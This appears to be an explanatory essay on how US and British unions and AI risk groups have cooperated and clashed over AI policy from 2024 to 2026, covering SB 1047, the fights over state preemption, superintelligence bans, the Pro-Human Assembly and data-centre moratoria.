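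An employer can profit from replacing a worker with a program even when they know it does the job worse. Suppose a clerk's work brings in £30 an hour and costs £25, which leaves the employer £5. A program gives much worse answers and brings in only £12 an hour, but it costs £2, which leaves £10. The employer gains by dismissing the clerk, although customers get a worse service. This works best where customers can't easily leave, as with a government office or a company whose rivals have all done the same. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call such technology "so-so". They think it is worse for workers than brilliant technology, because it takes their jobs without making the economy much richer or creating demand for labour elsewhere.

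In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive admitted that quality had suffered, and the company began hiring people again on flexible terms. According to the LPE Project, a network of left-leaning legal scholars, some other companies that claimed to have replaced workers with AI also quietly rehired them or gave the work to gig workers. The LPE Project also says that employers use the threat of replacement to make people work harder for less pay. In *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, an interview with Merchant, Hayes asked how a mediocre technology can still transform people's lives, and part of the answer is that employers can use it as an excuse for changes like these.

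So the sceptics did not contradict themselves, but their explanation accounts for less and less of what is happening. In Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of Garrison Lovely's book *Obsolete*, a software engineer dreads a question he keeps hearing in his office: "Why don't you just give it to Claude?" When he gives Anthropic's model a problem that has stumped his team, it usually produces an impressive answer within minutes. He feels replaceable because the machine is good at his job. AI may also be good at the jobs of the junior workers whom employers have stopped hiring, though the payroll data cannot show whether it does their work well or merely cheaply.

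A union's argument depends on how good the software is. Nurses who believe that a hospital's software is worse than they are can win over patients by saying so. Programmers whose software is as good as they are need a different argument, about who should receive the savings. Doctorow has supplied one that would hold even if the machine were excellent. He thinks that what a machine does matters less than "who the machine does it for and who the machine does it to".

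Some sceptics expect a financial crash to do more damage than automation. The LPE Project's writers argue that the real risk to millions of American jobs is the bubble that AI hype has inflated. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman considers this a retreat, and wrote in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* that "deniers" turn to the bubble once "it's just a silly parrot" stops working. That is unfair to anyone who held both views from the start, and a crash would hurt many people who have never used a chatbot. But a crash would be weak evidence about the technology, since Britain's railways remained in use after investors lost fortunes on railway shares in the 1840s.

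### The left's dispute of 2026

In his article, published early in 2026, Kagan-Kans mainly complained that left-wing intellectuals had decided AI was fake and so had nothing to say about a technology that might transform work. He compared them with conservatives who used to say that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere and therefore can't matter. He considered "It only predicts the next word" a similar mistake, because a true description of a small mechanism doesn't show how large its effects are.

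Kagan-Kans also explained how the mistake had spread. Researchers who expected rapid progress tended to leave universities for companies because companies had the computers they needed. The academics who remained were more sceptical, and the left trusts academics. Peer review is also slow, so papers appear one or two generations of models late. He admitted that the industry had earned some distrust. He quoted Matt Bruenig, a left-wing policy writer who does not think AI is autocomplete, on the years technology investors had spent on useless cryptocurrencies.

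Merchant replied in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. Polls showed that Americans were more worried than excited about AI, and coalitions across the country were fighting data centres, often successfully. The public had cheered the actors and screenwriters who struck over AI in 2023. He suspected that Transformer, which he called an effective altruist newsletter, was trying to change the terms of the debate. Aftermath, a website that took Merchant's side, noted that Kagan-Kans had held up Aaron Bastani, who wrote *Fully Automated Luxury Communism*, as a model for the left, although Bastani does not appear to favour generative AI.

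Kagan-Kans and Merchant were mostly measuring different things. Kagan-Kans had good evidence about what magazines said AI could do, and Merchant had good evidence about what voters wanted done with it. Later events have supported Merchant. In *A generative election*, Merchant (2026) reports that voters faced 41 local measures on data centres in November and chose to halt, pause or ban the centres in all but one. But Governor Newsom had vetoed Merchant's strongest example for workers, California's union-backed No Robo Bosses Act. Merchant also did not defend the parrot account. He told the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that he would not call AI useless and that few people dispute that it can write code.

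Catherine Bracy runs TechEquity, which leads a coalition of more than 40 labour, civil rights and consumer groups in California. In *The Critics are Right*, she mostly sided with Kagan-Kans. She thought the industry's own behaviour had caused much of the public's hostility, and that left-wing campaigners had wasted the opportunity by talking about governance frameworks while people worried about their children and the dignity of their work. She wrote that whether human-level AI is close doesn't really matter politically, because AI is already changing society.

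She is right about some policies. A rule that no one may lose a job on the decision of software alone makes sense however capable the software is. But other choices depend on a forecast of what AI will be able to do. If a union expects a crash, it should prepare for lay-offs and bailouts. If it expects AI to do most of its members' work within ten years, it should bargain for a share of ownership now.

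The review of *Obsolete* describes Lovely's attempt to get past the dispute. He divides the debate into worriers, accelerationists who want to build quickly, and critics such as Bender. He adds his own position, the "reformer", who blames both present harms and future catastrophes on competition, concentrated power and a lack of accountability. Worriers and critics both want to restrain the companies, but critics such as Bender agree with accelerationists such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen that hypothetical threats to human existence should not decide policy today.

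## Where do unions and AI risk groups work together, and where do they disagree?

Unions and AI risk groups lobbied together well before the left argued in 2026 about what AI could do. Their first big joint campaign was for SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic harm from the most expensive AI models. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, it would have required developers to write safety plans before training a model, be able to shut it down, assess its risks and accept outside audits. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and a new state agency would have overseen them.

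Several unions supported SB 1047, according to a statement by the bill's sponsors reprinted in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* on the EA Forum. They included the service workers' union SEIU, the food and retail workers' union UFCW, the Iron Workers, the California Federation of Labor Unions and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. They backed the bill although it would not have protected anyone's job or pay. The part closest to a union's usual work would have protected AI companies' staff from retaliation if they reported dangers.

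SAG-AFTRA urged Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047, writing that it knew "all too well the potential dangers that AI poses" and citing abuses its members had suffered without their consent, according to Worlab's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024), a repost of a report in The Verge. In their 2023 strike, the actors had won a rule requiring studios to get performers' consent before making digital replicas of them and to pay for using them. SB 1047 would have done little about such abuses, since a cheap model can copy an actor's face as well as an expensive one. But the alliance gave the union a precedent for regulating AI companies and the AI risk groups allies with millions of members.

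Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Governor Signs AI Governance Measures into Law* (2024) notes that he signed three other AI laws. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected to singling out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. Sarah Myers West had made a similar complaint about size thresholds, although she wanted more rules and Newsom was rejecting some.

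### Defending state laws

The next campaign successfully opposed a provision that would have stopped US states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. A committee of the House of Representatives approved the provision on 14 May 2025. Congress had passed no general law on AI, so the provision threatened the unions' state laws on automated management as much as the AI risk groups' hopes for another SB 1047.

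Five days later, more than 100 organisations protested in a joint letter, the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The signatories included the SEIU, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), National Nurses United and Encode AI, a youth-founded group that had co-sponsored SB 1047. Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, also signed, two years after she attacked the pause letter. The letter covered hiring, health care and sexual deepfakes, as well as biological weapons and cyber-attacks on infrastructure. The signatories acknowledged that they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the budget package.

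In June, the AFL-CIO (2025) and 32 other union bodies sent senators a list of harms by occupation. They said secret algorithms were setting nurses' schedules and patient assignments, warehouse technology was monitoring workers even in the bathroom, and AI firms were using writers' and performers' work and likenesses without permission. The unions didn't mention superintelligence. They came closest to the AI risk groups' case when they wrote that it was hard to predict what AI could do in a year, let alone in ten. The signatories included the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) and several other construction unions.

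The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes both the Teamsters union and Encode AI, an AI risk group. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. State attorneys general and many Republicans had also opposed it, so unions and AI risk groups cannot take all the credit.

The AI industry tried again that autumn to get a ban on state AI laws, this time in the annual defence bill. In November the AFL-CIO (2025) urged representatives not to include the ban, and Congress again left it out. In December President Trump issued an executive order intended to block state laws instead. The unions and their allies had defeated the ban in Congress without having to agree on which laws the states should pass.

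### What the joint texts ask for

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a shorter demand, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in", and has more than 71,000 signatures. Its introduction lists "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" as the first concern and extinction as the last. This was a large change of emphasis from the one-sentence statement of 2023, which mentioned extinction but not work.

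However, jobs appear only as a reason for the ban. The ban would not stop employers from replacing many workers with AI that falls far short of superintelligence. It would also let companies build a superintelligence that could do almost everyone's job, if scientists judged it safe and voters wanted it. Workers' only protection would be the public's power to refuse consent, and they would have to use it before the superintelligence was built.

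The announcement *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names scientists, clergy, a retired admiral and Prince Harry among the signatories, but no union leader. Fortune (2025) reported the institute's poll, in which 64% of American adults thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was provably safe and controllable, and 5% supported the unregulated status quo. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, cited the second figure to claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, because some of the 95% may have wanted only light regulation or had no opinion.

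Randi Weingarten, president of the AFT, told The Verge (2026) that she and her colleagues had spent a lot of time talking to Tegmark over several months. In early January 2026 he brought about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans, without telling them who else was coming. According to an extract from The Verge in the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), union representatives and organisers who had urged Sanders to run for president sat with church leaders and Trump supporters.

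Unions and AI risk groups both support *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published on 4 March 2026. Its supporters include the AFT, SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute (the federation's technology arm), the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI. MIRI's chief executive also signed, as did Catherine Bracy's TechEquity and the Windfall Trust, whose plan for sharing AI profits came out of the AI risk communities. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, counts 33 principles in the declaration, divided into five groups.

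The principles repeat the October demand on superintelligence and add that companies should not design systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves without human involvement, resist being shut down or control weapons of mass destruction. Under the principles, executives should also face criminal penalties if the systems they are responsible for cause catastrophic harm.

Two principles concern jobs. The prosperity that AI creates "should be shared broadly", and decisions about how AI transforms work "require democratic support" and may not be imposed by company or government decree. The second is closer to what socialists have asked for than the Windfall Clause is, because it covers who decides as well as who gets paid. But neither principle mentions wages, dismissal or collective bargaining, and an employer could accept both without changing anything at work.

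Some AI risk groups then backed the unions' agenda. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) is a letter that the AFL-CIO Tech Institute helped to organise in the spring. Its signatories wanted federal law to set minimum protections for workers that states could exceed. Encode AI signed at the start, and the Future of Life Institute had joined by 7 May. The letter covers discrimination, privacy, workplace surveillance and economic security, but not superintelligence. It is the best evidence that AI risk groups sometimes support workers politically without getting an extinction clause in return, though signing a letter takes much less effort than campaigning for a bill.

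### Sanders takes up superintelligence

Senator Sanders, whose politics had centred on wages and billionaires for decades, took up superintelligence in 2026. In February he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at MIRI's offices in Berkeley, according to Transformer. In April he held a press conference with Weingarten, Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, and Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers. According to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*, he said that the richest people on Earth wanted to "replace human workers" and called for a moratorium on AI data centres while policymakers assessed their effects. Fain asked for a 32-hour week, which some AI enthusiasts also expect.

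In a speech on 28 April, Shuler called AI the biggest threat to working people "of our lifetime", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026). She meant threats to safety, privacy and job security, and wanted immediate legislation. The next day Sanders brought American and Chinese AI experts to the Capitol to discuss a different danger. Common Dreams describes him calling for talks with China, common safety standards and progress towards a treaty against uncontrollable superintelligence. While much of Washington was treating AI as an arms race, Sanders applied the logic of nuclear arms control, that neither side is safe unless both hold back.

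In early September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced plans for a bill. According to Phillips, it would ban the development of superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI research until the United States had a strict new safety regime. It would also direct the government to seek treaties, perhaps like those on nuclear and biological weapons. The ban would be stricter than the Future of Life Institute's demand, because no scientific consensus or change in public opinion would lift it.

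A permanent ban would need a legal test for superintelligence, which is hard to write when the same generation of systems can prove famous theorems and make up a ship's cargo. The pause would be easier to enforce if regulators measured the computing power that companies used for training. The pause would also slow some job losses, but employers could still use the AI they already had, so Sanders still needed his separate moratorium and the unions still needed workplace laws.

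### A stage shared with Bannon

On 15 September 2026 the Future of Life Institute held the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Javaid (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs* that the event aimed to make Congress work faster. Sanders, Shuler, Weingarten and SAG-AFTRA's Duncan Crabtree-Ireland spoke, as did Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, who had also signed the October statement and the March declaration. Sanders said that society had had almost no say in the AI revolution and that Congress had failed to act under both parties, according to Democracy Now!'s *Bernie Sanders y Steve Bannon encabezan una “Asamblea Pro-Humanos” y reclaman regulaciones* (2026).

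The organisers of the "Pro-Human Assembly" launched a coalition of more than 50 groups to lobby state legislatures from January 2027, and a "freeze AI" campaign with a national walkout planned for 20 October. These details come from Joseph Kishore, a fierce opponent of the event, in the World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026).

Kishore accused Sanders and the union leaders of "politically legitimizing the fascist right". One speaker, Amy Kremer, had organised the Washington rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Another, Senator Marsha Blackburn, had promised to deport immigrants by plane, train or "starships". Kishore thought the alliance would steer anger at Trump and the political establishment in a reactionary direction. He also attacked the host institute for taking money from Elon Musk and the cryptocurrency billionaire Vitalik Buterin,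 and for offering $100,000 in 2022 to a foundation linked to Nya Dagbladet, a Swedish outlet that spreads antisemitic conspiracy theories. The institute withdrew that offer before paying.

Kishore offers no evidence that the speakers meant to weaken opposition to Trump, but his point about legitimacy is stronger. Unions have many immigrant members, and a farm or hotel worker who fears deportation could reasonably ask why the head of a union federation was helping Blackburn look like a friend of working people. The assembly's programme did not require Blackburn or Bannon to concede anything on immigration or the right to organise.

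The reply to Kishore is that unions need Republican votes and have already benefited from them. Blackburn proposed the July 2025 amendment that saved state AI laws, after backing out of a compromise that would have kept a weaker ban on them. In the 2000s Dale Carrico made a criticism similar to Kishore's, of left-wing transhumanists who worked with libertarians. But the transhumanists and libertarians were united by enthusiasm for technology and disagreed about nearly every policy. The assembly's members agree on particular policies, so a union can judge their alliance by whether those policies pass. So far the alliance has had more success blocking laws it opposes than passing laws it supports.

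Some people in AI safety dislike the broad coalition for the opposite reason. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that a populist movement could end up dropping extinction, the one concern he thinks AI safety exists to address. Popular policies, such as a data-centre moratorium, are also not always good ones. Alex McCoy, who runs left-wing coalition work at Humans First, Kremer's organisation, answered that Congress would legislate for whichever groups turned up. McCoy thinks unaccountable investors and executives are the cause of both the danger of extinction and the anger about jobs and surveillance.

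McCoy is right about turnout. In March, a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Their signs included "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER". The "SAVE OUR JOBS" banner that Transformer mentioned from coverage of the event was in an AI-generated image, which showed a much bigger crowd.

Leicht's worry has some support too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that AI safety's new allies do not necessarily share its most extreme fears. In a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. The March declaration kept a ban on superintelligence, but the unions' letter to Congress left the subject out. A bill written to please everyone at the assembly would probably deal with children and liability before superintelligence or jobs.

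By October the campaign group Guardrails Action was also warning midterm candidates that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*).

### The fight over data centres

The hardest dispute is among unions themselves. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want a national moratorium on new AI data centres, and many labour-focused critics support them. Construction workers stand to lose most from a moratorium. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that private non-residential construction spending, excluding data centres, fell nearly 8% in the year to June 2026. Data centre spending reached a record $6.5 billion in July and accounted for all the growth in private non-residential construction. In Northern Virginia,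 data centre work has given members of the electricians' Local 26 far longer hours and let the union take on hundreds of apprentices.

The building unions have formal ties to the AI companies. North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March, and in April a labour agreement for a data-centre campus that Oracle and OpenAI are building in Michigan. Construction unions have since lobbied against state and national limits on data centres. The IBEW told the Senate in 2025 that unregulated AI threatened workers. It may still believe this, but its members now earn their living building the data centres that unregulated AI runs on.

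Don Slaiman, Local 26's political coordinator, argued in the New York Times in August that people who want streaming, online banking and chatbots should support data centres. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union (OPEIU), answered in the Guardian that labour should unite against building them because of the technology they make possible. Turner represents office workers, whose jobs are among the most exposed to AI. Both men could be right about their own members' interests, since electricians earn wages from the construction this year and office workers may lose jobs at some unknown later date.

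This difference in timing makes a federation slow to act. The AFL-CIO has been reluctant to side with the seven in ten Americans who oppose an AI data centre in their own area. According to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026), Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, said at the federation's June convention that Newsom's latest order on AI promised only "more research" when workers needed action, but she and other union leaders also rejected the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez moratorium. Weingarten spoke at the event where Sanders unveiled his legislation, but later said that the AFT did not support a national moratorium. Mills Rodrigo concludes that unions cannot use public anger about data centres unless they agree among themselves or overrule some of their most powerful members.

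Mills Rodrigo adds that more working-class Americans than ever have savings that depend on AI companies' share prices. A crash would hurt them too, so an anti-AI campaign that succeeded too suddenly could cost a union's members part of their pensions.

An opinion article on Common Dreams proposes a narrower moratorium, which would stop only facilities intended to train the largest new models until their developers meet enforceable standards on safety, the environment, labour and transparency. It argues that a general halt would also affect hospitals, universities and ordinary computing. The narrower moratorium suits the AI risk groups best because it targets the race to superintelligence. It would be awkward for electricians, since the largest sites provide the most work. It would also be hard to enforce, because companies can use the same chips to train a model and to run it for customers,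 so regulators would have to see what the computers were doing after the building opened.

Workers Vanguard's *Labor Must Lead Fight Against AI Bosses* (2026), from a Trotskyist group, argues that the people who build and run data centres have great leverage because AI matters so much to American power. Their unions could use it to win better wages, organise in the South, where unions are weak, and gain control over the technology with local communities. This leverage is a version of the coal miners' power that Timothy Mitchell described, and using it would give the electricians and the office workers a common cause.

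Unions have real leverage while a data centre is being built, but a finished one needs far fewer workers. Agreements for big American construction projects also usually forbid strikes until the work is done, in return for good pay and union hiring, so a union that signs one in effect gives up this leverage.

### Training and contracts

Teachers face a milder version of the same problem. In 2025 the AFT set up a $23 million academy to train its members to use AI, with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Teachers get free training and can tell the companies what goes wrong in classrooms, but the companies paying for it also want schools as customers. Weingarten has still endorsed a ban on the superintelligence that these companies hope to build, though she has been more cautious about the data centres they need now.

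Most unions want to bargain over AI rather than abolish it. NewsGuild-CWA (2025), which represents journalists, told senators that it "does not oppose the use of AI" and had more than three dozen contracts that cover it. The contracts protect jobs, control how employers use AI, and set up joint committees to deal with problems. SAG-AFTRA's terms on digital replicas work the same way. The Teamsters want a federal rule requiring robotaxis to carry a safety driver, which would keep the job rather than just share the savings from eliminating it.

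Contracts cover only people who have a union. To protect everyone else, unions need laws, and they have had less success with those than with joint statements. After Governor Newsom vetoed California's No Robo Bosses Act in 2025, its supporters tried again. The California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) describes their new bill, which would forbid employers to rely solely on software when disciplining or dismissing a worker. The state Senate passed the bill 29 to 9 before the committee's hearing in June.

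European unions have taken a similar line. In April 2024 Britain's Trades Union Congress (TUC) published a draft law, the *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill*. It would require employers to consult unions before using high-risk AI on staff, let workers request human review of automated decisions and challenge unfair dismissal by AI, and give unions a right to the data employers hold on their members. The European Trade Union Confederation wants an EU directive on software that manages workers. The TUC's bill has no provision on superintelligence, and in 2023 the TUC objected to the Bletchley summit's focus on the most advanced systems. Data workers' unions in Kenya and elsewhere also bargain with employers, and the American joint texts offer them very little.

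The table shows where the main organisations stand. A dash means an organisation took no prominent position on that issue in these campaigns. The AI risk groups are firmest on superintelligence, and the unions are firmest on the workplace.

| Organisation | Ban on superintelligence | Data-centre moratorium | Job protection | Bargaining over AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFL-CIO | Tech Institute endorsed a declaration that calls for one | Has not backed one; some state leaders are against | Yes | Yes |
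| American Federation of Teachers | Yes, until safe and publicly supported | Against a national one | Yes | Local unions negotiate contracts |
| SAG-AFTRA | Yes, until safe and publicly supported | — | Consent and pay for digital replicas | Yes, in contracts since the 2023 strike |
| NewsGuild-CWA | — | — | Yes, in contracts | Yes, in more than three dozen contracts |
| OPEIU | — | President opposes data-centre construction | Yes | — |
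| North America's Building Trades Unions | — | Member unions lobby against | Wants the construction work | Labour agreement for the Michigan site |
| Trades Union Congress (Britain) | — | — | Yes, including against unfair dismissal by AI | Wants a legal duty to consult unions |
| Future of Life Institute | Yes, until safe and publicly supported | — | Signed the 2026 letter to Congress | — |
| Encode AI | Yes, until safe and publicly supported | — | Signed the 2025 and 2026 letters | — |
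| PauseAI | Yes, and a pause on advanced AI now | — | Only the declaration's general principles | — |
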